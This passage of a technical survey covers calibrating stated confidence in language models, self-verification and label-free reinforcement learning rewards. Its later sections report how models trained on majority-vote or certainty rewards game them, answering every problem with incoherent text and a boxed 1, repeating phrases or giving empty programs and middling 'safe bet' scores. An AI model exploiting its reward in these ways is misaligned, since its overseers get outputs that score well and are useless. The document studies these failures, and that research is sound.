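One obstacle to reaching the optimum is that reinforcement learning only adjusts the responses the model already produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models on mathematics problems and found that each stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, including the wrong ones. They proved that the update for any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 0.3 once in a hundred responses, a group of eight responses will contain a 0.3 only about 8% of the time, so training will rarely reinforce 0.3 even when it would have received a higher reward.

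Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model mostly moved its confidence among a few common values until the average was about right. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. However, on the full set of mathematics benchmarks, RLCR still ranked answers better than correctness-only training, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.73.

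Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For a question the model solves 40% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is 0.4. They then balance the data so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns the low targets from its wrong responses without learning to imitate their reasoning. Starting from CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, and AUROC rose on both. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved.

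*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) changed the reward instead. The model states a second confidence within its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward penalises a gap between the two confidences, and when the answer is wrong, it penalises a high second confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, ECE was 0.18, against 0.22 for RLCR, and accuracy was 56.5%, against 54.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE improved from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, improved on both measures.

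### What the answer key is doing

All of these methods need outcome labels, because $z$ appears in the formula. RL-ARC doesn't grade the reasoning, but it still uses the answer key to determine which penalty applies. CalibSFT has to grade 50 responses per question before the main training starts. The label also defines what the confidence means. Damani and colleagues checked HotpotQA answers by exact string match, so a model that learns this reward perfectly will state the probability that its wording matches the reference, which is a little different from the probability that its answer is right.

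*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on confidence labels that depend on reference answers, although it describes them as derived from the model's own self-consistency. Each label is the percentage of ten sampled answers that match the reference answer, so it measures the model's accuracy on that question. The training worked well. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. But this is a supervised result, so it is little evidence of what agreement alone could achieve.

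Suppose a trainer drops the answer key and uses the stated confidence itself as the reward, so that $R = q$. The reward no longer depends on the answer, so the best policy is to state 1 every time. GRPO would train the model toward this policy. In a group of three responses that state 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, only the last has a positive advantage, whether or not it is right. Once every response states 1, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no training signal.

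### Targets from the model itself

A label-free method therefore needs a target that the model can't raise just by stating higher confidence. One candidate is the self-consistency rate, or vote share. If the trainer keeps the Brier score but replaces "right" with "matches the majority", the best confidence to state is the probability of matching the majority. That equals the probability of being right only if the model's agreement tracks its accuracy. When eight responses in ten make the same mistake, the target confidence for that mistake is 0.8. Evidence from Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that this target is most reliable for base models that answer directly, and much less reliable for instruction-tuned models or step-by-step reasoning.

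Another candidate is P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses it to correct stated confidence while the model is in use. In the paper's method, SECL, the model answers a question and states a confidence. The original model, without the later updates, then computes P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives, and SECL converts these into a relative score. SECL compares answers because models tend to affirm whatever answer they see.

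If the stated confidence and the score differ by more than one bin on a ten-bin scale, SECL trains the model to move its confidence towards the score. The step is half the gap, with the gap capped at 0.15, so a stated confidence of 0.9 with a score of 0.3 gets a target of 0.825. The updates change only an add-on, about 0.01–0.02% of the model's parameters. They run in bursts of 50 questions, which start when a shift in the entropy of the model's outputs suggests that the type of question has changed.

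Hedna and colleagues ran four small models through a stream of 2,000 questions from four benchmarks:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of the P(True) score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

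SECL reduced calibration error by 56–78% without using an answer key in any of its updates, and the final error was lower than that of the P(True) score it trained on. But AUROC, which measures ranking, fell for three of the four models, and the P(True) score ranked answers better than the trained confidence in every case. A developer who wants to decide which answers to withhold would do better to use that score directly, though this takes about six forward passes per question instead of SECL's 1.8 to 4.6. The improvement in calibration also depended on the order of the questions. With the benchmarks in reverse order, it shrank from 63% to 16% for Llama 3.1-8B.

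Using the original model as the judge keeps the target from drifting as the model is updated, but it doesn't correct errors the judge had from the start. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the P(True) score with the self-consistency rate over ten samples and changed nothing else, Llama 3.2-3B learned the overconfidence of its own votes, and its ECE rose to 0.432, about two and a half times its level before any training. On Qwen 2.5-3B, the P(True) score was no better calibrated than the stated confidence to begin with, and SECL brought no improvement.

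A developer can't tell these cases apart without labels. Hedna and colleagues picked their four models because the P(True) score was better calibrated than the stated confidence, a comparison that requires correct answers. They also chose settings such as the burst length by comparing ECE, which was 0.114 with bursts of 20 questions instead of 0.050. The training updates don't need labels, but deciding whether to use the method and how to set it up does. This probably takes far fewer labels than training on them would, but somebody has to collect them for each new model, and ideally for each new kind of question.

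### Calibrated and still useless

A model that assigns 0.6 confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A developer who filters with that score must either accept every answer, with a 40% error rate, or reject them all. The score also gives no training signal when used as a reward in GRPO.

A second model with the same overall accuracy states 0.9 for half of its answers and 0.3 for the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE can't distinguish it from the first model. But its AUROC is 0.81, and accepting only the answers at 0.9 gives a 10% error rate on half of the questions. The average Brier penalty is 0.24 for the first model and 0.15 for the second, and RLCR's reward averages 0.36 for the first and 0.45 for the second. So when an RLCR-trained model ranks answers poorly, the cause is probably something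 other than the reward, such as a narrow range of stated values or the model's inability to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Some real results show milder versions of the constant score. Hedna and colleagues also tried standard corrections that fit a simple curve to labelled answers. These had a lower ECE than SECL, but for one Llama model they put nearly all confidence scores between 0.44 and 0.56. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. When Jang and colleagues assigned their confidence labels at random, ECE rose by only 0.05, to about 0.11, which is roughly half the untrained model's ECE. Much of an improvement in ECE can evidently come from a model no longer stating near-certainty, even if it gets no better at telling which answers are right.

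*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and to score pairs of its own programs, using test suites to determine correctness. The verifier's reward depended on the gap between its score, scaled from 0 to 1, and the true outcome. In an early form of this training, the model learned to give every program a middling score such as 0.5, which *V1* calls the "safe bet" collapse. Such scores are never very wrong, but they can't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. They also don't maximise a reward equal to 1 minus the gap. If a program has a 60% chance of being correct, a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average, while a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5.

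The fix was to give a reward only when the score was within 0.2 of the outcome. A score of 0.5 then gets no reward, which pushes the model towards scores near 0 or 1. But a score of 0.6 also gets no reward, even when it is an honest estimate, so this method gives up calibration to get scores that separate programs. The scores shouldn't be read as probabilities, but the tradeoff is reasonable for choosing among candidates. With 16 programs per problem on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench-v5, the model's choices solved 53.9% of the problems, compared with 47.4% for a version that learned to score programs one at a time.

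Singh and colleagues also encountered a form of giving up. If both programs in a training pair could be wrong, the model might start writing empty programs, which are very easy to judge correctly. They prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program, and finding those pairs requires the test suites.

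## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

It isn't obvious what a model's judgement of an answer could add when the same parameters produced the answer. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out that training a model on its own outputs shouldn't be able to create information that the model lacks, but they argue that a model can hold information that is hard to extract by sampling.

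Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time, but a developer who draws many samples and takes the most frequent answer will almost always get the right one, because the model already gives that answer the highest probability.

Checking an answer can also be computationally easier than finding it. A model has to try many divisors to find the prime factors of 8,633, but it can check the answer 89 × 97 with one multiplication. A model that multiplies reliably but often makes mistakes during the search could reject most of its own wrong factorisations.

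### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a quantity that measures how much a verifier's judgement adds. Let $f$ be the model that answers, $g$ the model that verifies, and $J(f)$ the average score of $f$'s responses, which is simply its accuracy if right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The verifier gives response $y$ to question $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns that score into a weight. Reweighting the responses gives a new distribution, and the *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy this adds:

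$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y)), \qquad \text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

In self-verification, $g$ and $f$ are the same model. The simplest weight is 1 for responses that reach a threshold and 0 for the others, which removes them. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, filtering raised accuracy from 60% to 82%. If all 1,000 were samples for one question, the gap would be 22 points.

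The reweighting happens separately for each question, so a score that is the same for every response to a question has a gap of zero. Such a score also provides no training signal in GRPO.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point from filtering. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain on that question and averages the results. In the example, the relative gap is about 55%, because filtering gains 22 of the 40 available points.

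The gap can differ from the improvement that training produces. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own accepted responses, two of the models improved by more than the gap in the first round, because fine-tuning also taught them the answer format the grader required.

### How the gap varied

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released in 2023 and 2024. For each question they sampled 128 responses and one verdict on each. The table gives some of their results on GSM8K, the school-level math problems, with gaps in percentage points.

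| Model | Accuracy | Gap, probability of "Correct" | Gap, written check | Gap, tournament | Relative gap, written check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 14.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.8% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 21.8% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
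| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 20.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 13.8% |

The first method is a version of P(True) that uses the words "Correct" and "Incorrect" and keeps the top fifth of the responses to each question. The second is a written check, in which the model briefly justifies its judgement before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The third is a five-round tournament, in which the model compares responses in pairs and eliminates the worse one in each pair.

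The relative gap tended to grow with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues describe this growth as monotonic for some methods, including a written check that ends in a score from 1 to 10. But in their figures for that method, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 has a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion one (5.5% against 6.9%). They also conclude that small models can't improve themselves. That holds fairly well for written checks, but two of the three small models they name, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained a few points when the verifier used the probability of "Correct".

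That probability gave inconsistent results. Using it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, while a written check by the same model raised it by 1.8 points. The methods also made partly different mistakes, so combining them often helped. For Qwen-2 1.5B, the gap was 5.3 points with the probability, 2.8 with the 1–10 score and 7.7 when a response had to pass both.

Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers. A larger verifier widened the gap, and a larger generator narrowed it, presumably because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot.

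Repeating the process brought little further gain. After two or three rounds of training on accepted responses, the gap on GSM8K was close to zero at every model size. Single responses were right more often than before, but the chance that at least one of many samples was right had fallen. This loss of variety disappeared when responses were filtered using reference answers, but remained when a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that training concentrates the model on wrong answers that its verifier accepts.

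All these measurements required an answer key, and so did choosing the thresholds, because Song and colleagues reported results at the ones that worked best. The best threshold for a given task was similar across most models, so a developer could perhaps find it with a small model and reuse it on a large one. Song and colleagues caution against expecting the threshold to transfer to a different task.

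The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use, and current frontier models make so few mistakes on GSM8K that little gap is left to measure. Even in 2024, Song and colleagues did not find the trend with scale in two of the three instruction-tuned families they tested.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues developed a theory of training a model on responses that it scores highly itself. They call the process *sharpening* because it moves probability towards those responses. The score could be a vote share or a prompted verdict, but their theorems use the log-probability of the response under the original model, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. With this score, the aim is a model that nearly always gives $y^*(x)$, the original model's most probable response.

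Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can be very hard, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, doesn't always find it. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three endings, so each of those responses has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time it starts with "B", which it follows with the same ending 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with "A" and therefore produces one of the 20% responses instead of the 36% one.

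In the simplest training procedure that Huang, Block and colleagues analyse, the model samples $N$ responses to each of $n$ questions. The trainer keeps the most probable response to each question and fine-tunes the model on those. This can work only if $y^*$ turns up among the samples, and the *coverage coefficient* measures how hard that is:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

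If the most probable response has a probability of 5% on every question, the coefficient is 20, and 50 samples include that response 92% of the time. If its probability is 0.1%, the coefficient is 1,000, and 50 samples include it 5% of the time.

The main guarantee limits the share of questions on which training fails, meaning that the new model $\hat\pi$ gives $y^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With $N = N^*\log(2/\delta)$ samples per question, the following holds with probability at least $1-\rho$:

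$$\mathbb{P}_{x}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{n} + \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. More questions shrink the first term, and more samples per question shrink the second. For a fixed $\delta$, halving the limit takes twice as many questions and twice as many samples per question, so four times as many responses.

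The theorem assumes that the training questions are typical of the questions the model will face. It also assumes that one of the possible models reproduces the best-of-$N$ choices exactly, and that fine-tuning finds the model that best fits the selected responses. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method limited to sampling responses and reading their probabilities can succeed with far fewer samples than best-of-$N$ fine-tuning. A reinforcement learning variant that deliberately explores can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only if the model class has extra structure and the best response leads the others by some margin.

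Taken literally, the coverage condition is hard to meet. A 50-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has an overall probability of about 1 in 70,000, and written reasoning is usually much longer. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore also prove versions in which a response almost as probable as the most probable one is good enough. Final answers are easier to cover, since many responses lead to the same answer. With 50 samples, the models they tested almost always produced at least one right answer, although several of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

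The guarantee concerns the model's most probable response, which may be wrong. If that response is a common misconception, successful sharpening makes the model give it almost every time. Repeated training on majority votes carries the same risk, since it sharpens the model towards its most frequent answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether the response a model prefers tends to be right. The most probable of 50 responses was more accurate than a single random sample for every combination of model and task they tried. It did not always beat greedy decoding, sometimes because the most probable responses were short and left out the reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on its most probable responses raised accuracy on the competition problems in MATH by 19% relative to greedy decoding, but by only 2% on GSM8K. The fine-tuning used no answer key, but labels still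 affected the results, because the researchers trained only on combinations where choosing the most probable response had already worked well, and they reported the best checkpoint from each run.

### Puzzles with a short check

Self-checking should help most when the check is a short calculation. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, one solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which is hard to find but takes only three arithmetic steps to confirm. Researchers have used Countdown, a similar puzzle in which the target number varies, to train models on their own judgements.

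However, the model has to be able to carry out the check. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid, with explicit instructions for checking a solution. Self-verification raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8% and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 1.7% to 7.2%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 did not improve, and Llama 3 70B did slightly worse. Yet many of the smaller models had improved by checking their math answers, even though checking seems to have less of an advantage over solving in math. Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training data contain many examples of people checking math but few of people checking sudoku.

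### Facts

A model usually has to recall the answer to a factual question rather than calculate it. If it never learned who won an obscure election, it can't work out the winner, and it may need the same missing knowledge to judge a proposed name. Song and colleagues found that self-checking made almost no difference on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts changed that by less than 0.3 points.

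Later work complicates this result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models from four families on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They then tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could judge a proposed answer. All four families learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and the gap between the two abilities usually shrank with further training. After continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

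Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for events with very little coverage in the training data, such as older lottery draws. Extra reasoning effort did not meaningfully change recall or overall verification accuracy.

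The two sets of results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be checked, while Song's models checked their own. If GPT 5.4 judged its own basketball scores as well as it judged the supplied ones, the answers it accepted would be right 87% of the time instead of 50%. The model would probably do worse, because a wrong answer it generated is one it already judged plausible. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether models can improve their answers by filtering them.

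They also found that recognition can lag behind recall. After they retrained models on sentences that gave a new answer to an old question, the models stated the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position in a neighbouring week. A self-check could therefore approve an outdated answer.

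### Research proposals

A right answer is even harder to define when a model judges the quality of a research idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

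Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other frontier models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Random guesses on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range. But its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

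Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they had been warned not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

The expert labels also have weaknesses. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and also objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which succeeded, so a model that disagreed with the experts could have been right.

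The models were also judging proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, not their own. *TASTE* therefore doesn't measure the generation-verification gap, though its results give little reason to expect a model could pick out the best of its own proposals.

Models do much better when they can learn from experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, with an efficiency equivalent to 2.3 times as much computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each experiment gave the model new outside information, which a model doesn't get when it judges its own answer.

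## Rewarding agreement and certainty: early gains and later collapse

Unlike an answer key or an experiment, a vote among a model's own samples or a score computed from its token probabilities adds no new information to training. Using either as the reward can still raise accuracy a lot at first, sometimes as much as training on correct answers. But if training runs long enough on enough questions, accuracy usually falls again, sometimes almost to zero, while the reward keeps rising.

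### Training on the majority answer

Training with a majority-vote reward works like ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the model's most frequent answer replaces the reference answer. After each update, the majority answers to the next questions come from the updated model.

If five of eight responses answer A, two answer B and one answers C, the mean reward is 0.625. The A responses have an advantage of +0.375 and the others −0.625, whether or not A is right.

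Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, ran this loop on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, which they trained separately on each benchmark:

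| Benchmark | Single-response accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, accuracy stayed close to that of a run trained on the same 500 problems with their correct answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the model started barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the votes probably contained little information to train on.

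Training raised the model's accuracy above that of the original model's majority vote. He and colleagues found that a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8%, while single responses from the trained model averaged 68.1%. (They label this comparison AIME 2024, but the trained scores match the AMC results above.) One reason for the further gain is that the pseudo-labels improve along with the model, since each new vote uses the updated parameters.

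Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them with an average of 624 tokens. The untrained model probably lost marks on easy problems because its responses were too long or didn't state an answer in the expected form, and a vote can correct both faults.

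*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* uses the same reward, which it calls Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), but mostly tests on problems outside the training set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one of three collections: about 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 old AIME problems, or DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. On each, held-out accuracy peaked at about double the untrained model's. With MATH and AIME, this peak roughly equalled the peak from training on correct answers. With DAPO, SRT reached about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached.

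### Training on certainty

A certainty reward replaces the vote with a score computed from the token probabilities of each response. Intuitor uses self-certainty. EM-RL and RENT reward low entropy, and EM-RL also has a version that uses the average log-probability of the tokens. RLSC uses the probability of the whole response. RLSF (van Niekerk and colleagues) ranks several responses by the gap between the top two token probabilities in the final answer, then trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

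Most of these scores do not require extracting and comparing final answers, so they also suit tasks such as programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such rewards by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. With the best reward, token entropy, the model scored 16.6% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, while a model trained with test suites had reached 15.4% by step 100.

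A vote eventually becomes unanimous, and then every advantage is zero and training on that question stops. Certainty scores almost never tie, so they have no such stopping point. The original GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Three responses with average log-probabilities of −0.10, −0.11 and −0.12 get advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, the same as three responses with −0.10, −0.50 and −0.90. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards its most certain response just as strongly when the differences in certainty are trivial.

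### How a vote hardens

He and colleagues analyse the majority-vote reward with a standard objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the reference.

Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model gives the majority answer, adding up every response that reaches it, and let $q$ be the probability after training. The expected reward is simply $q$. The cheapest way to change $p$ into $q$ is to scale all the majority responses by one factor and all the others by another, so the objective becomes

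$$q - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives the optimum:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor.

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, the right answer has 0.30, and the remaining 0.30 is scattered over other answers. With $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 2.72:

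| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The right answer started only ten points behind, but after three rounds a group of eight samples usually does not contain it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains vote share each round.

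The table treats the model from each round as the reference for the next. If the reference were always the original model, the odds would be multiplied only once, and the wrong answer would stay at 0.64. Fixing the reference would make little difference in practice, because developers use much smaller values of $\beta$. At 0.005, which He and colleagues tried, $e^{1/\beta}$ is more than $10^{86}$, so the model can become nearly certain of the majority answer even with a penalty tied to the original model. Their default runs had no KL penalty.

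### Does the geometric rate hold?

The main theorem from He and colleagues states that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. It relies on two assumptions, either of which may not hold.

One assumption is that the majority answer never changes. This is reasonable with a very large number of samples, and the majority answer stayed the same throughout a check on four problems with 1,024 samples each. But the training runs used eight samples per problem. In the example above, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one in about 29% of groups of eight and tie with it in another 16%. The wrong answer still has the advantage on average, but an early run of lucky votes could put the right answer permanently ahead.

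The other assumption is that each step makes progress. In the body of the paper, this means only that the probability of the majority answer rises at every step, which isn't enough. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.45, then 0.475, and keeps halving its increases will never pass 0.50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that step's optimum. If the fraction is $\eta$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is the gap between the majority answer's probability and 1, then once the gap is small

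$$\varepsilon_{k+1} \approx \varepsilon_k\left[1-\eta\left(1-e^{-1/\beta}\right)\right]$$

This equals $e^{-1/\beta}\varepsilon_k$ only when $\eta = 1$, meaning that every step reaches the optimum. A single gradient update covers only part of the distance. Convergence is still geometric, but with $\beta = 1$ and steps that cover a tenth of the distance, the gap eventually shrinks by 6% per step instead of the 63% implied by the stated rate, and the wrong answer in the table takes about 38 rounds to reach 0.93 instead of three.

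Near the end, each step probably doesn't cover even a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. When the majority answer has a probability of 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous and produce no update, so the steps get smaller relative to that distance.

The measured gap shrinks roughly geometrically over the range the paper covers. For one of the four problems, it was 20.1% at step 20, 6.9% at step 30, 2.3% at step 40 and 1.0% at step 50, a reduction of about 10% per step. That rate comes from one run with 1,024 samples, and the theorem could not have predicted it.

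A bigger limitation is that the theorem explains why a model stops correcting a wrong majority answer, but not why accuracy would collapse. If every question kept its original majority answer, training would end with a model that always gives that answer. Its accuracy would equal that of the original vote, which is normally higher than the accuracy of a single response. For accuracy to collapse, the majority answers themselves have to get worse.

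### Rise and fall on a large training set

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems with a majority-vote reward, using 64 problems per step and eight responses per problem. At first, the model's accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a model trained on correct answers. It then fell, while the majority-vote reward kept rising. *Reward accuracy*, the share of responses whose majority-vote reward equals the reward an answer key would have given, also fell.

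SRT's run on DAPO followed the same pattern. Held-out accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, just as the pseudo-reward and the divergence from the original model jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. Qwen3-14B-Base, a model twice the size, also collapsed on DAPO.

A model that answers 1 to every question gets the full reward without having to read the questions, because all its responses agree. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* points out that this policy is optimal for the objective, so a long enough run could be expected to find it when it is easier to learn than solving the problems. The theorem's first assumption rules out this failure, because the majority answer to most questions has to change before it becomes 1.

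To see whether better settings could prevent collapse, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses, the KL penalty and the mini-batch size for five different rewards. Some of these settings had a large effect on when a model collapsed. With a majority-vote reward, 32 responses per problem led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 led to collapse within 220, while a run with eight stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More responses make each vote more reliable but also more consistent, so the model becomes fixed in its answers sooner. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates caused collapse within 20 steps, probably because most of those updates used votes from an older version of the model. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

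They then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a basic limit of such rewards and that tuning only postpones it. The evidence for this is good for the majority vote but less complete for the other rewards. With self-certainty, for example, the model neither collapsed nor improved much when they varied the number of responses, and it did not collapse during their tests with a KL penalty.

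### Three ways to fail

The five rewards did not all fail in the same way. Majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually, and with separately tuned settings neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 50-token response has a probability of 0.005. A model can therefore increase its reward about seventyfold by leaving out 40 tokens of reasoning.

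Rewarding low entropy or high average log-probability led to repetition. Suppose a response has 100 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then repeats one phrase for 900 tokens, with an entropy of 0.01 per token, the average for the whole response drops to about 0.06. The reward rises sharply, although the reasoning is no more certain. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, but it did not fail in this way.

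Dividing by length removes the incentive to be brief but can create an incentive to pad. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it creates neither incentive, but SRT's model still eventually produced incoherent text when trained with it.

### One problem at a time

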